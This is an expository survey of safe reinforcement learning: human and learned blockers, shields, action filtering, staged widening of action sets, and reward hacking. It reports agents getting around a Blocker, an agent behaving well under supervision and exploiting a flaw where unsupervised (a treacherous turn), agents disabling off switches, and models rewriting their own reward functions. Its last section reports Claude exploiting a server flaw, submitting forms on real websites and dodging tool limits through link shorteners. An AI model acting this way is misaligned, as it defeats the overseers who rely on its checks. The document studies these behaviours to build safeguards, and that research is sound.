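New tools can give an agent new ways to do harm as well as to earn reward. Action elimination removes an action only after trials, while action masking requires a rule that someone already knows. Without such knowledge, a learner avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar enough for the experience to carry over.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) consider two ways around this problem. An agent could make its mistakes in a simulation, but accurate simulations of people are infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent could also start by imitating a careful human, but any difference from the human's behavior can lead to an unsafe action, and later reinforcement learning can introduce more differences. The remaining option is to check each action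 before it reaches the environment, which requires either a person watching the agent or a model of what its actions do.

### An overseer who is roughly right

Whenever Abel and colleagues' program blocks an action, it reports that the agent has stood still and stores the state and action in a table. Once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action, the table is complete and the overseer can stop watching, but the overseer can't tell from the table when that has happened.

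The researchers tested the protocol on Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which they added a large negative reward for exceeding a speed limit. A program compared each action with the limit. Over 400,000 actions, the unprotected agent learned to avoid high speeds and ended up close to the protected one, but its total return over the period was about five times worse. That gap is unsurprising, because only the unprotected agent could incur the large negative reward. The false reports of standing still did not visibly harm learning, which is a more informative result.

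A second experiment used blocking to speed up learning. A taxi on a 10 × 10 grid had to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a destination. If the agent tried to drop the passenger anywhere else, the program blocked the action and returned a reward of −0.01, which kept the agent out of many useless states. Blocking increased Q-learning's total reward. The gain was much larger for R-MAX, an algorithm that treats untried actions as highly rewarding. With blocking, R-MAX solved the task after a few episodes.

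In both experiments, the program knew exactly what to block. Abel and colleagues also give a rule for an overseer with only approximate knowledge. Suppose the overseer has an estimate Q_H of every optimal value Q*, and no estimate is off by more than β. The rule keeps an action a in state s if

Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

and blocks it otherwise. The best action always passes this test. Its own estimate is at most β too low and any other action's estimate is at most β too high, so it can be at most 2β behind the highest estimate.

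The rule also limits how bad a surviving action can be. The action's true value is at least its estimate minus β, its estimate is at least the highest estimate minus 2β, and the highest estimate is at least the best action's true value minus β. Together, these give

Q*(s, a) ≥ max Q*(s, a′) − 4β

The rule keeps the best action in every state, so it causes no pruning error. But the January 2017 version of the paper also concludes that the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below optimal. This does not follow, because Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards, and a learning agent may choose badly at every step.

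Take a single state with two actions that pay 1 and 0.6 each time, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1. Always taking the better action is worth 10. Taking the worse one once and the better one from then on is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. If the overseer's estimates are 9.9 and 9.7, both actions survive. Yet always taking the worse action is worth only 6, so the agent loses 4 instead of the promised 0.4. The correct limit allows for a loss of 4β at every step:

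4β + γ4β + γ²4β + … = 4β/(1 − γ)

In this example, the limit is exactly 4. With γ = 0.99, it would be 40.

The rule can still help prevent catastrophes, because catastrophic actions usually have far lower values than other actions. In the lava grid, stepping into the lava is worth at least 200 less than staying out, so the rule blocks it whenever β is below 50. However, β is the overseer's largest error in any state. If the overseer overlooks one lava cell, the error there is about 200, and the rule may let the agent step into it.

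### Human blocking in three video games

Saunders and colleagues had people block dangerous actions in three Atari games. Nothing in these games is truly catastrophic, so the researchers picked one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

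For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict these decisions from the screen and the chosen action. They set its threshold to block some harmless actions rather than miss a harmful one. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

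Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong and Space Invaders, and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. Agents in this game tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting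 mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples and retrained it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also penalized some agents for catastrophes but stopped blocking their actions after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

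Penalties alone don't prevent catastrophes during training, because the agent has to cause a catastrophe to receive the penalty. The agent also forgets what it has learned. Once it avoids a catastrophe, it no longer gets data about it, while training on other situations keeps changing the network's weights. Eventually the agent tries the catastrophic action again and has to relearn how bad it is.

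To test this explanation, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still protecting it. The table shows attempts per episode.

| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent samples its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the attempts while learning continued, but switching off learning did in both cases. During continued training, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even after the agent had mastered the game, whereas a block stops such an action even if the agent has forgotten to avoid it.

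### From four hours to 110 days

The time a person has to spend watching is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each such attempt. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4 hours.

The figure was this low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, after 200,000 frames, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. Agents that learn faster can make the problem worse because they stop providing examples sooner.

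In Space Invaders, the agent stayed to the left of the left barrier after being blocked there, so it rarely reached the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling would have taken 70 hours, which they avoided by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character can fall off ledges in many rooms. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all, and a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

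The researchers suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes while a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the agent approaches something dangerous or unfamiliar. The second idea saves time only if the program that calls the person never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

### Calculating what to block

If the designer knows enough about the environment, a program can calculate which actions are dangerous without needing any examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a program a shield. A shield requires a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do.

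One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. Once changed, the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it can close the valve again, filling the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain after the valve closes.

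The program finds these limits by treating the task as a game against the environment. It starts with all the states that obey the safety rule. It then removes every state where no action is certain to keep the agent in the set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The shield blocks any action that might take the agent out of the final set. Every state in that set has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent inside, so the agent always has a safe choice as long as the model is correct.

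A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving task, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded agents obeyed the safety rules throughout training and in most tasks learned faster than unshielded ones. In Seaquest, where the rules covered when a submarine had to surface, the shield did not change how well the agent learned.

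*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this process for grid worlds. Its software generates a model of the environment, calculates the risk of every action in every state once before training, and masks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In a task with slippery ground near lava, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent at least a certain distance from the lava. Such thresholds still allow some risk, which adds up over many episodes.

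### When safety costs no reward

Removing actions can create a pruning error, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter creates none compared with the best safe policy. The safe set is the largest set of states in which the agent always has an action certain to keep it inside the set and away from failure. A perfect filter replaces an action only if it might take the agent out of this set, and always replaces it with one that cannot.

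The proof relies on the filter leaving safe actions unchanged and replacing unsafe ones with safe ones. A filtered agent can therefore produce the effects of every safe action and no others, so it can do as well as the best safe policy, but no better. The filter and the environment together form another MDP, so learning methods that are guaranteed to converge in ordinary MDPs keep that guarantee. In simulated robot tasks, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and, by the end, performed as well as or better than unfiltered agents.

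The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that the probability of failure is exactly zero. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at every step, whatever it does, it has no safe states and the theorem doesn't apply. A real filter may also block safe actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an overcautious filter could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever.

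### Replacing, projecting or masking

Krasowski and colleagues divide methods with hard safety guarantees into three groups. Suppose that commands range from −1 to 1, that only those from −0.2 to 0.6 are safe, and that the agent would send 0.8 if unrestricted.

| Method | What it does | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | substitutes a random safe action or a fixed fallback | any value from −0.2 to 0.6, or the fallback |
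| Projection | substitutes the nearest safe action | 0.6 |
| Masking | lets the agent choose only among safe actions | 0.5, with the ray mask described earlier |

The choice of replacement method affects which actions the agent tries. If the agent picks commands at random from the full range, 60% of them are unsafe. Random replacement spreads these evenly over the safe range, while projection moves them all to −0.2 or 0.6, so the agent tries those two values far more often than any value in between. Krasowski and colleagues found that projected actions also tended to leave few safe actions for the next step, so several unsafe choices in a row could quickly exhaust the agent's safe options.

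One study compared the methods on stabilizing a simulated drone in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms with ten runs of each. Every unfiltered algorithm broke the safety limits during training, even after its performance had levelled off, and none of the filtered ones did. Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the program unable to find any safe action.

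The result for masking is weaker evidence about masks in general, because the mask in this experiment could only represent safe regions as boxes centred on the full range of commands. Stolz and colleagues later developed more flexible masks, which beat random replacement in the obstacle task but only matched it in the drone tasks, where fewer actions were safe. The researchers suggest that masks work better than replacement when the safe region isn't too small.

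Projection also removes information the agent could learn from. Actions of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.6 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward which of them was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. If the projection is the last step of the policy, changing the chosen action from 0.8 to 0.79 does not change the executed action, so the policy gradient for that choice is zero. Treating the projection as part of the environment reduces the problem, but building it into the policy worked as well or better in a range of tasks when combined with a suitable penalty for the distance between the chosen and executed actions.

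Penalties also helped with both replacement and projection in Krasowski and colleagues' comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training value estimates on the action actually executed after filtering. In the drone experiments, doing this helped with projection but hurt with replacement.

### Harm that takes several steps

Blocking dangerous actions makes exploration safe only if harm comes from a single step, the overseer or filter recognises it in advance, a safe action always remains, and the filter stays accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

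Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could avert at the last moment, so that harm always came from a single step. A Pong paddle, for example, can always turn back just before it enters the forbidden zone. But the mistake that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. Abel and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car, which can brake in time if it is moving slowly but not if it has a lot of momentum. A car moving at 20 metres per second that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a cliff, blocking the last step over the edge cannot save it. The overseer would have had to block the acceleration or make the car brake earlier.

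In some tasks, a step is harmful only in combination with earlier steps. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds contains bombs on which a robot may stay for at most two steps in a row. The robot's current position does not show how long it has been there, so the shield keeps track of this history as part of its own state.

The premise is therefore false for many real dangers, but a filter can still work without it if its model covers enough steps. A person or classifier that judges one action at a time needs to recognise the point of no return, which is harder than recognising an imminent crash. The textbook also describes recovery policies, which learn to take over when the agent is likely to enter an unsafe state and steer it back.

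### Recognising harm in advance

A calculated filter can detect only the dangers in its model, and it needs accurate information about the current state. A car's filter cannot protect a pedestrian whom the sensors miss. Calculating the safe set is also difficult for complicated systems. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one standard method becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. Even their two-dimensional drone has six, and they used a different method for it. Neural networks can approximate safe sets for larger systems, but an approximation may include unsafe states.

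A program can also learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first collects transitions, then estimates a range of plausible probabilities for each one and builds a shield that allows for the whole range. It uses ranges because a single best estimate can be badly wrong. If a step near the lava goes well in all of 100 trials, the estimated risk is zero, but a step with a true risk of 3% would also go well 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. With too few samples, the ranges in the study were so wide that no shield could meet the required level of safety. But collecting more samples near the lava exposes the agent to the danger that the shield is meant to prevent.

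A trained classifier's perfect record on a small test is also weak evidence that it will block every catastrophe in a much longer run. If a classifier blocks all 120 catastrophic actions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% at the 95% confidence level. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, or 1,000 times in 100 million frames. At a miss rate of 2.5%, about 25 of these attempts would succeed. The actual Pong Blocker missed none in the experiment.

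Human overseers can recognise dangers that nobody has formally defined, but they need time to react. Saunders and colleagues assume that an overseer needs at least a tenth of a second per observation, so humans can't oversee tasks that run faster than this and can't be slowed down.

### When no safe action remains

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield guarantees a safe action by construction. Krasowski and colleagues prove a similar result for any filter that verifies an action only if every state it might lead to is safe and also has a verified action. If the agent starts in such a state, it can stay safe until the end of the episode. Both guarantees fail if the agent starts outside the safe set or if the model of the environment omits something that can happen.

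Simpler blocking methods do not check this condition. When Abel and colleagues' protocol blocks an action, it sends nothing to the environment in its place. This is harmless in a grid world, where nothing changes until the agent acts, but it could be catastrophic for a drone, which may fall if it receives no command.

The Road Runner Blocker had a different weakness. When it blocked an action, the agent had to choose again, so the researchers always allowed the action with the lowest predicted risk of catastrophe to ensure that at least one was available. If every action in a state leads to a catastrophe, the Blocker therefore lets one through. No filter can prevent a catastrophe once the agent is in such a state, so the filter has to keep the agent from reaching it.

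Other people or machines can sometimes cause harm whatever the agent does, as when another driver hits a parked car. Designers therefore often settle for a weaker standard, under which the agent must not cause an accident but is not responsible for one it could not avoid.

### Filters and changing behaviour

A classifier learns from the states and actions in its training data, but a learning agent keeps reaching new ones. In Road Runner, random exploration occasionally produced a death that the Blocker missed. These deaths led to more points, so training made them more frequent. The agent thus got around the Blocker without needing to know that it existed. A small error in the Blocker became a large one in practice because reward favoured the cases it got wrong.

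The Pong Blocker was much more reliable. It also prevented every catastrophe for agents with other designs, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The danger in Pong depended simply on the paddle's position, so 120 examples covered it well. For more varied dangers, Saunders and colleagues suggest having the human return periodically to label new situations.

A calculated shield does not depend on examples of the agent's behaviour, so a new strategy cannot make it less accurate as long as the model covers the states that strategy reaches. However, the model must also match the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds once something happens that their model excludes, such as water flowing into the tank at 3 litres per second. Krasowski and colleagues describe earlier systems that check during operation whether the observed transitions still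 fit the model. Such a check can reveal a wrong model, but possibly only after the agent has relied on that model.

Some recent methods update the shield during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates it continuously with new data. An agent that takes only the actions the current shield allows learns nothing directly about the others, so the researchers also have to consider exploration beyond the shield. They describe the result as a trade-off between safety and exploration.

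*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a safe set and enlarges it in stages, much as other methods gradually add actions. It uses one batch of data to propose a larger set and a separate batch to certify it. If the same data were used for both, a lucky run of safe outcomes could lead the method to propose an unsafe extension and then appear to confirm it. Someone must still supply the first safe set, so even this method requires prior knowledge.

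## How learners respond to a restriction and to its removal

A filter changes which actions reach the environment, but the agent keeps learning while the filter runs. Depending largely on the learning algorithm, some agents learn as if the filter did not exist, while others learn to get around it. This difference affects how much a developer can conclude from an agent's good behaviour before giving it more actions.

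### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this situation with a modified-action Markov decision process. It is an ordinary MDP plus a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is simply π(a|s), and with a mask it is the masked policy. The function may depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. It can therefore also represent a supervisor who simulates the agent before letting it act.

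An agent might avoid a modification by moving to states where it applies less, for example by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. An agent might also change its policy so that it doesn't trigger the modification in the current state, and they call a tendency to do this an adversarial policy incentive.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to enter a room. The best action inside is worth 10, but nine times out of ten a supervisor replaces it with one worth 2. Entering itself earns no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

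Q-learning uses the maximum value over the next actions, so it values entering at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The supervisor doesn't affect this calculation. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges on the optimal values of the unmodified problem if every action in every state keeps reaching the environment, which a permanent mask prevents.

SARSA uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum value. The next action could mean either the one the policy picks, which virtual Sarsa uses, or the one the environment receives, which empirical Sarsa uses. Once the agent almost always picks the best action, virtual Sarsa also values entering at 9, and it converges on the same values as Q-learning under similar conditions. For empirical Sarsa, the next action is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 on average, so entering is worth about 2.5. If an unsupervised room is worth 5, empirical Sarsa goes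 there, while the other two algorithms choose the supervised room.

Empirical Sarsa accounts only for future modifications. Inside the supervised room, it would still pick the action worth 10. It may also never settle on a policy, since its equations have no solution in some problems.

Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep the changes that increase total reward. They make no assumptions about how actions lead to rewards, so they can adapt to a modification in any way that increases reward. Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications even though it is on-policy. This contradicts earlier researchers' suspicion that off-policy methods ignore modifications while on-policy methods adapt to them.

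These results also depend on which action the agent records. In Abel and colleagues' protocol, the agent records the action it chose even when the program blocks it. The block then becomes part of the environment's transitions, and Q-learning does adapt to it. By choosing which action the agent records, a designer can decide whether Q-learning adapts to a modification, as long as the modification depends only on what the policy does in the current state.

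### Good behaviour in a simulation

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built a small task in which an agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality. In 10% of episodes it gets the opposite of what it chose, so it experiences both. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Aborting carries a penalty of 3.

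Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort. The table shows the policy each algorithm learned, which was the same in all 100 training runs. The average rewards are undiscounted and follow from the numbers above.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
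|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task as intended would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well under supervision so that its supervisors will let it act where more is at stake. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

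The evolution strategy could find this policy without understanding the supervisor, because it only had to keep changes that increased reward. But to follow the policy, the agent must be able to tell the simulation from reality. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that in this model an agent's decision can depend on the state but not on the result of the modification. Here the simulation and reality are separate states. If they looked identical, the agent would have to act the same way in both, and honest completion would earn the most reward.

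Two grid tasks show how ignoring modifications to an agent's actions can cause problems. In one, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. None of the algorithms got both tasks right when the agent recorded the executed action.

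An agent that ignores a restriction has not learned to comply with it. If the supervisor in the simulation task left, the Q-learning agent would immediately exploit the flaw in reality. The experiments did not include policy gradient methods such as PPO or GRPO, so they do not show how language models trained with these methods would respond.

### The argument for widening in stages

Growth schedules add actions to speed up learning, but a developer could also add them in stages for safety. Agents make most of their mistakes early, so they should start with actions that can do little damage. The developer then adds each slightly riskier action only after the agent has behaved well, and removes it if the agent misuses it.

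This argument assumes that actions that are harmless separately are also harmless together. But an office assistant that can both read files and send email can leak a confidential file, which neither ability alone would allow. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly as actions are added. Ten actions allow 100,000 five-step sequences, and an eleventh adds 61,051 more.

If the harm depends on the state that a sequence of actions leads to, a shield can check each action against that state, and the developer does not have to test every sequence. In the office example, the shield could remove email as soon as the assistant opens a confidential file. This works only if the developer realises that opening the file changes what email can do.

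Adding actions in stages also assumes that good behaviour with few actions predicts good behaviour with more. Early good behaviour is evidence of this only if agents that would misuse the new actions already act differently from those that wouldn't. Suppose one in ten agents trained in a certain way would misuse email, but all of them behave equally well without it. Even after a thousand episodes of good behaviour without email, the chance that a given agent would misuse it is still 10%.

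The best test is to let the agent attempt the new action while a filter blocks it. Suppose the action is sending email, and an agent inclined to misuse it would try to do so in half of the tests, independently each time. Five tests with no attempted misuse would then lower the estimated probability that the agent is so inclined from 10% to about 0.35%. The Pong agents that kept attempting blocked actions show that such attempts can reveal what an agent would do without the filter.

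But the calculation fails if an agent behaves differently during tests. The simulation task is a small example of staged widening, because the supervisor lets the agent act in reality only if it would behave well in the simulation. Q-learning failed this test, as it should have, but the evolution strategy passed it and then exploited the flaw. Tests are therefore more convincing if they look just like normal use and if training doesn't reward the agent for passing them.

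*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that trained language models in a series of environments, each easier to game than the last. In less than 1% of cases in new environments, the models rewrote their own reward functions, something they had never practised. Further training against gaming did not eliminate this behaviour. According to the review, such a sequence of environments may not arise naturally. Still, the result suggests that developers should take minor exploits seriously before adding actions that allow worse ones.

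Adding actions can also change previously good behaviour. The agents whose performance collapsed when researchers removed their masks had excellent records with the masks in place. A developer therefore has to check that an agent's policy still works with the larger set of actions before relying on its record.

The hardest problem for staged widening is that an agent may cause harm the first time it uses a new action. If an agent's first use of a delete command destroys the only copy of a database, removing the command afterwards will not recover the data.

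Experience with old actions can help show whether a new one is safe, because the two are often similar. If a robot has safely pushed a door with a force of 10 newtons, 11 newtons may be safe too. Developers can also test a new action on a copy of the environment or make its effects reversible, for example by backing up a database. None of this helps if the action is irreversible, impossible to simulate and unlike anything the agent has done. Developers then need other evidence that the action is safe, however long the agent has behaved well.

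### Finer control and a flawed reward

A developer who adds actions also needs a reliable measure of good behaviour, and the reward may not be one. Pan and colleagues showed this in their traffic experiment. They trained agents on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, then evaluated them on the true reward.

The agent chose the acceleration of some cars, and the researchers rounded each choice to the nearest multiple of ε. For example, 0.73 becomes 0.5 when ε = 0.5, and 0.7 when ε = 0.1. A smaller ε gave the agent finer control, which lowered the true reward but barely changed the proxy, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have had no reason to stop adding finer actions.

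This evidence about action sets is fairly limited because it comes from one environment and one network size. The agent also gained no proxy reward from its finer control, so the drop doesn't show that it found an exploit that earned more. The researchers saw clearer exploitation when they varied network size instead.

In one traffic task, for example, cars had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the agent's cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving. Suppose ten highway cars drive at 25 metres per second, but all eleven cars drive at 20 if another one merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the average speed is 22.7 rather than 20, although the stopped car never arrives.

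Pan and colleagues studied nine pairs of proxy and true rewards. In five, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, which they call a phase transition. Several small increases in capability can therefore cause no problems before another lowers the true reward. The same risk exists when a developer adds actions one at a time.

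Greater capability sometimes improved results. In the shooting game Riverraid, the proxy reward favored staying alive while firing as few shots as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks typically flew better and scored higher, because survival also earned points. However, some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

Later evidence on capability is also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Weaker and stronger models both did well on the visible tests. The stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores, but even the strongest had one. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited the reward less when the researchers improved it, but increasing model size without improving the reward was not enough. Even in the best condition, a model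 with 32 billion parameters exploited the reward 11.9% of the time.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, found that in one environment visible exploitation appeared only above a certain model size, much like the earlier phase transitions. Training may matter as much as size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and a version trained further with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale, because exploitation rates depend heavily on the task and its setup.

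*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risk of reward hacking grows with capability and that autonomy amplifies it. The *SpecBench* result counts against treating the claim about capability as a general rule. The claim about autonomy is more relevant to action sets, since an exploit does more damage if the agent can act on important systems. But these comparisons between models do not isolate the effect of extra actions. Isolating it would require training the same model with action sets of different sizes, as in the traffic experiment.

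### Widening only where a step is certifiably safe

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) addresses the problem that an action can cause harm the first time an agent uses it. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, starts with a set of states known to be safe and adds a new state only if measurements show that it is safe before the agent goes there.

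Each state has a safety value r(s) that must be at least h. The agent doesn't know these values, but it can take noisy measurements in the states it visits. It also knows that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If l(s′) is a lower bound on the safety value of a state s′ in the current safe set, the algorithm certifies a state s at distance d(s, s′) when

l(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h

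Suppose h = 0, L = 2 and the lower bound at s′ is 5. A state 2 units away has a safety value of at least 1, so the algorithm certifies it. A state 3 units away could have a value of −1, so the agent has to take more measurements first.

The agent may enter a state only if the state is certified and the agent can reach it from the safe set and return through certified states. Among these states, the algorithm considers those where a good measurement could enlarge the safe set, and sends the agent to the one whose safety value is most uncertain.

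The lower bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measurements and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If the model's assumptions hold, the agent never visits an unsafe state, with probability at least 1 − δ. It also explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. At each step, the rover could move one metre in any of four directions. Climbs steeper than 30 degrees might damage it, so the algorithm allowed climbs of up to 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres per step. The area also contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

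SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without entering the crater or attempting an unsafe climb. A version that checked that each step was safe, but not that the rover could return safely, soon reached a state from which it had no safe route to its next target. In the crater, a series of permitted steps could leave the rover trapped, which SafeMDP prevented by also requiring a safe way back. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb, as did a rover that moved at random.

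The test did not check the formal guarantee, however. Turchetta and colleagues used safety margins of about 1.4 standard deviations, while the theorem's formula would require hundreds of standard deviations by the end of the run, even if it allowed a 5% chance of failure. They also tuned the model's settings to the terrain and certified steps directly from the Gaussian process, without the limit L. The result shows that a less cautious version can work on one map.

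Each assumption rules out one kind of failure. If safety can change abruptly, a measurement beside a cliff gives no information about the next step, and the researchers note that safe exploration is then impossible without other knowledge. If the true L in the earlier example is 4 instead of 2, the state 2 units away could have a safety value of −3, even though the algorithm has certified it as safe. If moves have random results, a known way back may not work when the agent needs it. Without a safe starting set, the agent may do harm before it has measured anything.

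The method may also leave a pruning error. If an unsafe ridge separates the rover from a flat plain, the rover can never reach the plain, however safe the plain is. A useful measure of distance is even harder to find for an office assistant. Reading and deleting a file may involve almost identical commands, but the agent learns very little about one from safe experience with the other.

### Restricting lying without removing actions

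Some unwanted behaviour doesn't correspond to a fixed list of actions. In the card game Coup, players hold hidden cards that entitle them to certain moves, but they may claim cards they don't have, so whether a move is a lie depends on the player's hand. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) used this game to test a restriction on lying itself.

They split the reward into separate parts for winning, challenging opponents, lying and baiting opponents into false challenges. The agent learns a separate Q value for each part and picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

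m₁Q₁(s, a) + m₂Q₂(s, a) + … + m_KQ_K(s, a)

The weights form the strategy mask. A weight of 0 makes the agent ignore that part of the reward, and a negative weight discourages the behavior that part rewards.

For example, suppose a bluff is worth 6 for winning and 2 for lying, while an honest move is worth 5.5 and 0.3. With a lying weight of 1, the scores are 8 and 5.8, so the agent bluffs. With a weight of 0, it still bluffs, because 6 is more than 5.5. With a weight of −1, the scores are 4 and 5.2, so it plays honestly. Strategy masking is only a soft restriction, however, because the agent would bluff even at a weight of −1 if the bluff were worth 9 for winning.

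Keane and colleagues trained an agent to value only winning, then changed its lying weight and let it play 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies and it won less often. With negative weights, it almost never lied and its win rate barely changed, probably because lying was useful in only a few situations.

Because the researchers changed the weights only after training, the agent had no chance to learn a way around the change. Its opponents also had no chance during the test to learn that it had stopped bluffing. Opponents who knew this could infer its cards from its moves, which might lower the agent's win rate in longer use.

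The lying reward also counts only successful lies. A negative weight therefore does not directly discourage a lie that an opponent is sure to expose, although being caught makes winning less likely. In Coup, a program can easily tell whether a player is lying, so an ordinary mask could have removed every dishonest move. Unlike that mask, strategy masking lets a developer adjust how strongly lying is discouraged without retraining the agent. But it works only for agents that learn values, and someone still has to identify the unwanted behaviour during training, which would be much harder with a language model's false statements.

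### Suspended internet access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic turned off its models' live internet access in internal tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes earlier cases in which its language model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, so one permitted service weakened a restriction on another. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

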